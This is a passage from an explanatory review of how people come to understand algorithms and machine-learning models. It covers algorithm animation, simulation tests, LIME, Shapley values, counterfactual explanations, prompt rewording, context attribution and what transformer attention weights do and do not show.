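Later research was somewhat more favourable. The eLearning Coach, a website on instructional design, lists three meta-analyses, including one by Höffler and Leutner (2007), that found people learned slightly more from animation than from still images. These averages cover many subjects, and the effect on students of algorithms seems to depend on what the test measures.

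Crescenzi et al. (2011) found that students with access to visualisations did significantly worse on theoretical questions about the algorithm they had watched. The researchers suggest that these students concentrated on the execution and paid too little attention to the theory. In Creel's terms, they may have gained more run transparency but less functional transparency.

*Empirical evidence that algorithm animation promoted understand of distributed algorithms* reports a clearer success. Students correctly answered significantly more questions about a distributed algorithm, one that runs on several computers at once, when they had a visualisation. In a randomised experiment with 421 undergraduates, *Evaluating Algorithm Visualizations, Debuggers, and Execution Toward Helping Students Understand Code* (2024) found that visualisations and debuggers generally worked about equally well, with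 a possible advantage for visualisations as the code became more complex. A debugger lets a programmer pause a program and inspect its current values, so the experiment mainly compared two ways of watching a program run.

### How people learn to use Gephi

Unlike the students in these experiments, researchers who use Gephi often have no teacher or test. *Unblackboxing Gephi*, by Jacomy and Emilija Jokubauskaitė, studies how they manage. Jokubauskaitė interviewed six users from media and communication studies, who tried the program on a sample of data beforehand and then talked through their steps with it open. The pair also reviewed 17 published papers and drew on about a dozen workshops they had attended, often as trainers.

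Some users thought they learned from the display. One praised Gephi's "very direct feedback" and said that working with the tool gave more insight into what it represented. Others followed steps they could not explain. One interviewee knew how to get a particular result but said, "I don't really understand why this is what I do".

Beginners often learned from step-by-step tutorials or in short projects that had to produce findings quickly. In the workshops, some trainees began to question what each step did to their results, while others saw the finished map as the main achievement, whether or not they could interpret it. Some of the 17 published papers also left out the layout settings, and others gave them without discussing how those settings affected the analysis.

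Critics call Gephi a black box even though anyone can read its code. *Unblackboxing Gephi* explains this by distinguishing two kinds of blackboxing. In blackboxing by inscrutability, people cannot get at the method, for instance because a company keeps its code secret. In blackboxing by embodiment, the method is available but people stop noticing that the tool is doing anything, much as people who wear glasses stop noticing the lenses. An early version of the paper called these opacity and transparency. The final version sensibly dropped both words as confusing, since "transparency" had meant almost the opposite of understanding a mechanism.

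Jacomy and Jokubauskaitė conclude that Gephi's problem is mainly one of embodiment. The smooth display that gives people a feel for the layout may also make the layout easy to overlook. They put much of the blame on tutorials and habits. For example, Gephi lists ForceAtlas2 among its other layouts and does not select it automatically, but people treat it as the default because its own paper and the teaching material present it that way.

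Jacomy helped create Gephi, so the conclusion that most of the problem lies outside the software deserves some caution. Six interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and nobody tested whether users who felt they understood the layout could interpret a map correctly. The study is still good evidence that both reactions occur, sometimes in the same person.

### An animated word cloud

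In *Interactive explanations* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes a more successful case. Willison had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for a program that draws word clouds, pictures in which words of different sizes fit together without overlapping. The program worked, and Claude reported that the program used "Archimedean spiral placement with per-word random angular offset". This description did not help Willison much. A walkthrough of the code made its structure clearer, but Willison still had no intuitive sense of how the placement worked.

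Willison then asked for an animation, which shows a box wherever the program tries to put a word. If the box overlaps a word already on the page, the program tries another spot, spiralling outwards from the centre. After watching this, Willison felt that he finally understood the method.

The Congruence Principle would predict this success, because the routine is itself a series of movements across a page. Willison could also choose when to watch the animation and had already read two explanations, which may have made it easier to follow. But this is one person's report of a feeling, with no test of understanding. Claude also made the animation from the written walkthrough, so if the walkthrough was wrong about the original program, the animation could be too. A person who finds such an animation convincing should still check it against what the program does.

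### Testing understanding by prediction

One way to test whether people understand a system is forward simulation, in which they see a new input, sometimes with an explanation, and predict the system's output. They do not have to work through the system's calculations, which Lipton's stricter test of simulatability requires, so researchers can use forward simulation on models that nobody could calculate by hand.

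A related test, counterfactual simulation, has two versions. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if the model refused someone a loan, the person might have to say whether it would still refuse if the applicant earned more. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares rules with weights as forms of explanation, participants instead have to find a change that would produce a different decision.

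Early results with machine-learning models were discouraging. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about pictures. The explanations available at the time did not help people predict its answers or failures, but practice with the model as a black box did. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on models that classified text or tables of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's decisions on tables, and explanations that compared a case with typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

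These experiments are easy to get wrong because people can often predict an accurate model's answers without understanding the model. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, chosen so that the models classified 80% to 90% of them correctly. If a model gets 17 of 20 articles right, a participant who ignores the explanation and classifies every article correctly will agree with the model 17 times, a score of 85%. The researchers therefore first had participants classify the texts without any explanation, as a baseline.

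*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) removes this shortcut by using a task in which neither knowledge of the subject nor visual intuition helps, so anyone who does better than chance must have learned something about the model's rule. The study measures whether people predict the model better when the explanations are more correct. It treats successful prediction as a minimum requirement, since a person who can predict a model may still make poor decisions when working with it.

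Language models make it possible to run the same tests on explanations that a model writes about its own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) scores such an explanation by how much it changes people's accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict 14 of 20 answers correctly without the explanation and 16 with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. A negative gain means the explanation misled them. A gain near zero is harder to interpret, because people who already predict nearly every answer correctly have little room to improve.

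The study uses other language models to make many of the predictions, which is cheaper than recruiting people. But an explanation that helps one language model predict another may not help a person, so the researchers also ran a test with people, using a sample of GPT-4's explanations, to see whether people and models agreed.

### When explanations raise confidence but not accuracy

People's sense that they understand something is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Micro-entries*, Block and Ragan point to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which a theory seems perfectly clear until the person who holds it tries to write it down and finds gaps. Someone who has watched an algorithm run, or read a fluent explanation of a decision, may never try to write down how it works and so may never find the gaps in their understanding.

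Explanations from language models can produce a similar overconfidence. In experiments that Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people who read a model's answers with its default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The experiments measured trust in the answers, not understanding of the model.

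Block and Ragan recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they expect it. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a correct prediction made for the wrong reason for understanding, and they couldn't tell a confident error from a wrong guess. They also propose repeatedly asking users, as they work, to write down the patterns they notice and how they explain them. This lets researchers see when a user's idea of the system changes and what the user was looking at when it did. The writing is also likely to improve users' understanding, so people who use the system without such prompts may understand it less well than those in the study.

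## What can be learned by changing the input and comparing outputs?

In a counterfactual simulation test, people guess what a model would do if its input changed. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see the output, without a display or access to the parameters.

The simplest use of this idea is to measure how much a model relies on one feature of the input, such as a loan applicant's income. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* describes shuffling the feature's values across a test set, so that each applicant gets someone else's income, and running the model again. If accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, the model relies heavily on income. But that drop is measured over all the applicants, so it doesn't explain why the bank turned down a particular one.

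### How LIME explains one decision

LIME is based on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe as a whole will behave simply around a single case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tried LIME on a model that sorted posts from online discussion groups into "atheism" and "Christianity".

To explain one post, LIME treats it as a list of words, each present or absent. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, and runs the model on every copy to get a probability of "atheism". It then gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original:

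π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is the distance between the original post x and the copy z, and σ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls. A copy that has lost two words counts for much more than one that has lost nearly all of them. Finally, LIME picks a small number of words and fits a linear formula g to the model's outputs f by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²

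The explanation is the list of chosen words with their weights in the formula. For photographs, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words, and greys them out instead of deleting them.

The model classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanations featured words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the model on websites about atheism and Christianity, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Most people without machine-learning training could pick the better model from the explanations, whereas choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would have meant picking the worse one.

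In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had all taken a machine-learning course and the fault was crude, so subtler faults may be harder to spot this way.

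LIME can also fail because of how it describes the input. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch explains the label, since the tint is everywhere. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even near the original case, no linear formula will fit it. Users can check the fit by comparing the formula's predictions with the model's outputs on the altered copies.

### Sharing out the credit with Shapley values

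LIME's users have to choose σ, the number of words and other settings by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a less arbitrary method in game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its output for a reference case.

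Suppose a model scores loan applications using income and credit history. The reference applicant has a low income and a short history, and the applicant who wants an explanation has a high income and a long history. The calculation needs four outputs:

| Income | Credit history | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 20% |
| High | Short | 50% |
| Low | Long | 30% |
| High | Long | 90% |

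Changing income first adds 30 points, and then changing credit history adds 40. Changing credit history first adds 10 points, and then changing income adds 60. Averaging over the two orders gives income (30 + 60)/2 = 45 points and credit history (40 + 10)/2 = 25. These add up to the full 70-point difference.

The general formula for the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

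where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP. They showed that, among explanations that credit each feature with a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The credits must account for the model's whole output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature counts for at least as much as before in every combination. They also found a way to weight the altered copies so that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values. Because 20 features already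 have more than a million combinations, programs usually estimate the values from a sample instead of calculating them exactly.

### What does it mean to leave a feature out?

The Shapley formula is unique, but *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that researchers get many different Shapley values for the same model. One reason is that most models cannot run with an input such as income left blank, so researchers have to choose what to put in its place.

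The choice of reference can change the result completely. If the reference applicant in the loan example had a high income and a short credit history, the score would start at 50%. Credit history would then account for all 40 points of the difference and income for none. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, and that filling gaps with zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change how much of the score is attributed to each input.

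Correlated features cause a different difficulty. Imagine a model that uses only income, in a town where a person's postcode reveals their income exactly. One approach fills in missing features by averaging over real applicants who share the known ones. Knowing either the postcode or the income then has the same effect on the score. If either raises it from 20% to 90%, each gets 35 points, even though the model never uses postcodes. Another approach replaces missing features with reference values. This correctly gives the postcode no points, but it means running the model on people who don't exist in this town, such as low earners in rich postcodes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) says that features are not independent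 in most realistic datasets. Reference values are the better choice for a programmer who wants to know what the model uses, but someone who wants to know which facts about a person are informative about the score may prefer averaging.

Unrealistic inputs are a problem for LIME too. Deleting random words leaves broken sentences, and a model trained on ordinary text may respond to the broken grammar instead of the missing word. *LIME-LLM* (2026) therefore uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text while keeping the other words fixed. Freely paraphrasing the sentence could change its grammar, vocabulary and tone all at once, so nobody could tell which change affected the output.

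### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about how the credit divides up than about what to do next. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people about a small change that would have led to a different decision, for instance that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. To find one, a program looks for an altered input x′ that makes

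λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here y′ is the desired output, d measures how far x′ is from the person's real data x, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends on how the distance d weighs changes to different features. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a simple distance led to a suggested grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. Scaling the distance by how much each feature usually varies led instead to a suggested exam score of 34.9 with the same grades. For the black students in the example, the program also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that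 a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race made no difference, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision because they involve so many choices. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

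The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that, like saliency maps, use gradients. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Two of the gradient methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. On data about criminal defendants with just seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants, so they tended to rank the features in opposite orders.

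Krishna and colleagues also asked how people deal with such conflicts. Their often-quoted result, that 86% either followed an arbitrary rule or did not know what to do, comes from the 14 people in a second study who said they had met disagreements at work. Half of them had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and about a third had no way of deciding. When the researchers showed participants conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons for choosing one concerned the method's theory or how new it was, rather than the explanation itself.

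Some of these conflicts arise because the explanations answer different questions. In the postcode example, 35 points and zero are both correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct without saying what each one assumes. This is little help to an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would raise their score, because that question has a right answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. That might reduce confusion for users, but the methods could still all be wrong when they agree.

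### Why SHAP can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some simple questions about a model, including whether raising a feature would raise the output, a whole family of methods may be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the case x and its average output over a baseline of other cases X:

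Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the same credit it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

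Suppose a model's only feature is income, and it gives an applicant a score of 70% at their income of £30,000 and 40% at a reference income of £10,000. Completeness requires the credits to add up to the difference between the two scores, so income gets 30 points. But the score might still be rising at £30,000, or it might have peaked at £28,000 and be falling. The credit is the same in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning a little more would help.

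Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this happens with any number of features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any amount of credit for a feature, some model behaves that way and gives the feature that credit, because its outputs far from the applicant can be whatever makes the credits add up. The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside this nearby range. The possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in the chosen way nearby and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

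Now suppose someone uses only the credits to decide whether the score is rising or falling. Let specificity be the probability of correctly saying "rising" for the hardest rising model, and sensitivity the probability of correctly saying "falling" for the hardest falling one. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, because it gives 50% for both. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and completeness is part of the reason it fails at these questions. Sarpong and Commey therefore misdescribe the theorem when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

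A theorem about the hardest models might not matter much for ordinary ones. If a model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the explanations with how the networks' outputs actually changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and the simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The networks were small, but these results are stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem alone.

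The researchers' alternative is to ask the model directly. An applicant who wonders about a higher income can have the bank change that number and run the model again. To find out whether a feature matters anywhere within a range, a researcher can try n random values and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature. This test then gives no false alarms, and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

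1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range. If L is 1, the range is 5% and the effect is just over 1%, five tries give a probability of about 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs.

### Rewording a language model's prompt

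*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that most of these methods suit tables of data better than open-ended text. Researchers often test language models more simply, by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning and checking whether the answer changes.

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning (cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026). That same year, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the prompt could change which model did best.

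Newer projects vary the prompt more systematically. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates changes such as typing errors, extra spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, and full paraphrases, so that researchers can see which ones affect a model. The changes in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) include rewriting an instruction in a legal, academic or casual style. In one case from *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such changes, a model correctly answered a science question by choosing the option that water changes to a gas as it boils. When the question was reworded, the model chose "Liquid water holds its shape" from the same options. A second language model had judged the two wordings equivalent, which is a necessary check because a rewording that changes the meaning of a question may also change the correct answer.

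If rewording a prompt changes the model's answer, the wording mattered. Knowing this is useful to anyone who relies on the model, but it doesn't explain why the answer changed. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) notes that researchers have often measured this sensitivity without learning much about its cause, and looks for a cause in the model's internal states.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

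People also give language models documents to work from and want to know which passages an answer depends on. ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, applies LIME's idea here. It removes random sets of sentences, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a linear formula with few non-zero weights. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources through long conversations, notes that a high score means the answer becomes less likely without the sentence, not that the model attended to it. In its tests, the conversations had a median of 77 sentences, but ContextCite made only 64 removals. When there are more unknown weights than measurements, many sets of weights can fit the results equally well, and the preference for few non-zero weights determines which sentences are credited.

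Removing one passage at a time avoids this problem, but if two passages state the same fact, the answer may stay the same when either is removed, in which case both score zero. A passage can also score zero if the model learned the fact in training, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines. Testing every passage separately also takes many runs, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few are enough to estimate all the effects at once.

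Language models also produce different outputs on different runs, but the guarantees for Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) analyse which guarantees survive this randomness in different versions of the method. In the loan example, suppose the final score was 90% when the program calculated the credit for income, but 84% when it calculated the credit for credit history. The credits would be 45 and 22, which add up to 67 and match neither the 70-point difference nor the 64-point one.

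*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adds that when a model writes freely, there is no known correct attribution to compare with. Researchers can check whether removing a sentence from the input has the predicted effect, but they have no record of which sentences the model used.

### Predicting behaviour from a sample

An observer can also try to predict a model's behaviour from its past outputs without explaining it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses some of a model's answers to infer what it believes, then predicts its other answers. For example, a model's estimate of an event's probability might predict which bets on that event it would accept. More capable models were more consistent across settings, so predicting their behaviour accurately required less information about each setting.

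Rare behaviour is harder to predict because it may never appear in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a given behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. Even when every probability is tiny, the largest one found grows predictably as researchers try more prompts. By extending this trend, they could forecast risks for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

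Such a forecast depends on which prompts the researchers sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) first defines a distribution of prompts, then estimates how often the model's responses pass a chosen threshold of severity. Using the same distribution for every model makes the comparison fair. But the estimated rate applies only to that distribution, and people who write different prompts, or who try to provoke such responses, may see them much more often.

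## What do a model's attention patterns show?

Studying a model by removing sentences from a prompt or rewording it requires running the model again, often many times. Attention weights require no extra runs, because a transformer computes them whenever it processes a text. They also look like an explanation, since they give each word a list of other words with a percentage for each. Researchers have displayed them for years and argued for nearly as long about what they mean.

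### How attention works

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An attention layer updates each vector with information from other tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, set out the calculation. From each token's vector, the layer computes three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, it compares the query of i with the key of every token j by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It divides this sum by the square root of the key's length d to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

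sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The layer then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. It multiplies this sum by one more matrix and adds the result to token i's existing vector.

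One set of queries, keys and values is called a head. A model has many layers, each with several heads. BERT, an early transformer for analysing text, has 12 layers of 12 heads in the version that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, so it computes 144 weights between any two tokens. A token in BERT can attend to the whole text, whereas in most of today's large language models it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

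People usually look at one head at a time. A heat map is a grid with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to, and darker squares mean larger weights. Other displays draw lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. Some heads produce striking shapes, and *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes several in Qwen3-8B, a language model. A dark diagonal means that each token attends almost entirely to itself, and a vertical line means that many tokens attend to the same one. When the model copies a phrase, large weights link the copy to the original.

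*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests that attention maps are appealing partly because they resemble how people read. It classes them as post-hoc evidence, which can suggest what an attention head does but cannot establish it. To establish it, researchers need to intervene, for example by switching off part of the model (ablation) and checking whether the output changes.

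### A large weight on a small vector

A heat map leaves out half of the calculation, because it shows the weights but not the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head is updating the last word of "The film dragged", with these numbers:

| Word | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| film | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| dragged | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |

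On a heat map, "The" would be by far the darkest square, but "dragged" contributes more than eight times as much to the result, and even "film" contributes more than "The".

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument about attention began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mainly studied an older kind of model. These networks first processed a text word by word in both directions, then applied a single attention layer. Their tasks included classifying film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital notes and answering questions about news stories.

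If attention shows which words matter, it should roughly match other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace calculated the rank correlation of attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and deletion generally correlated much better with each other than deletion did with attention.

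Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found such alternatives for many texts in every task, except for hospital notes that indicated diabetes, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map could not show why the model made its prediction, since a very different map would have fitted the prediction equally well.

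Serrano and Smith (2019) ran an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They asked only whether the weights identified the inputs that mattered to the attention layer itself, ignoring how the network had processed the words beforehand. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

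An input may contain several sentences that each suffice for the right answer, so Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. If attention ranked the inputs well, removing the highest weights first should have changed the decision quickly. Ranking by gradients worked better. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

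Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without requiring that any trained model could produce them. A film review of average length has about 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so their success in finding alternatives is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation without being the only one.

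Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by forcing the weights to be equal. They measured performance by F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For news stories, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights in that task proves little. For diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varied from that alone. For notes without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

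Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained new models to give the original predictions with different attention weights. This was harder than changing the weights for one text, but it worked. On film reviews, one such model had substantially different weights and scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. To test whether the new weights were as good as the old ones, they gave each set to a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ. The result was similar in two of the other three tasks, but in the fourth, on types of anaemia, the altered weights did just as well as the originals.

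The two sides' results are compatible. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention contains information about which words are useful for a task, but they acknowledged that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful account of a decision. The critics have the stronger case on whether attention shows which words produced a particular answer, at least for these models.

If two words have identical value vectors, moving attention from one to the other changes the heat map but not the layer's output. A later paper, *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), addresses this ambiguity by using algebra to remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, and proves that what remains is unique. The method does not merge sets of weights that produce different layer outputs, even when later parts of the network turn those outputs into the same prediction.

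The experiments also suggest that the trouble comes from mixing information between words before the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately before that layer, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith likewise found that attention did about as well as gradients, or better, when nothing mixed the words beforehand. This is a problem for interpreting transformers, where every layer mixes the words again.

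### Why do models attend to meaningless tokens?

Many attention heat maps of large language models have one dark vertical line at the far left and little else. The first token, usually a marker that opens the text, receives most of the attention although it has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention went to this marker in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

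The softmax formula helps explain this because it makes the weights add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when none has anything useful to contribute. But it can put nearly all its attention on a token with a very short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues found an example in the language model Gemma 7B. One head in the first layer attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In the text they examined, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head is close to inactive most of the time, even though the dark line makes it look active.

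The first token suits this role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so it never takes in information from the rest of the text.

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because too much mixing would make the tokens' vectors all alike. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. This experiment alone would be weak evidence, because removing the marker also gives the model an unusual input. But they also predicted from their theory that sinks would be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they confirmed both predictions.

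Sinks can form without a first token to attend to. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, and finds that their sinks move and often fall on blanks or placeholders. The sink has the shortest vector in these models too. Adding a token to serve as a fixed sink improved their performance.

Deleting the sink's column does not always leave a map that readers can trust. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries structured information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. A sink may therefore be nearly empty in one head or model and informative in another.

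### Weighting attention by vector length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed correcting each weight by multiplying it by the length of the vector it applies to, as in the last column of the table above. They tested this on BERT, where Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that a marker separating two passages received remarkably large weights, although changing those weights barely affected the model's predictions. The correction explained this discrepancy, because the larger a head's weight on the marker, the shorter the marker's vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so its contribution was small.

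Common words such as "the" also had short vectors, while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. BERT therefore reduces the influence of uninformative words in a way that a heat map of the weights cannot show.

Translation offers a better test, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a translation model and matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Two programs designed for word matching had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The result with contributions is comparable to those of the two programs, but it depends on choosing the right layer. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with contributions.

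The size of a contribution can also mislead. In the layer with the largest contributions, the error was 25.0% when the researchers matched German words to the English word the model had just taken in, but 83.0% when they matched them to the word it was about to produce.

### Following attention through the layers

Taking vector length into account does not correct for the mixing of information between positions. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "cabinets" may already contain information from "key". If a later layer attends to that position, the heat map shows attention to "cabinets", but the useful information may have come from "key".

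Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the attention back to the original words with a method they called attention rollout. They average the heads in each layer to get a table of weights A. Because each position also keeps its old vector, they count half of the new vector as coming from the position itself, which gives

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

where I is the table that assigns each position entirely to itself. Multiplying these tables for all layers gives the share of each original word in the final vector at each position.

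Suppose a text has two tokens. The first can attend only to itself, and the second gives 60% of its attention to the first in every layer. Because of the halving, the second position gets 30% of its content from the first token after one layer. The share is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30, or 51%, after two layers and about 66% after three.

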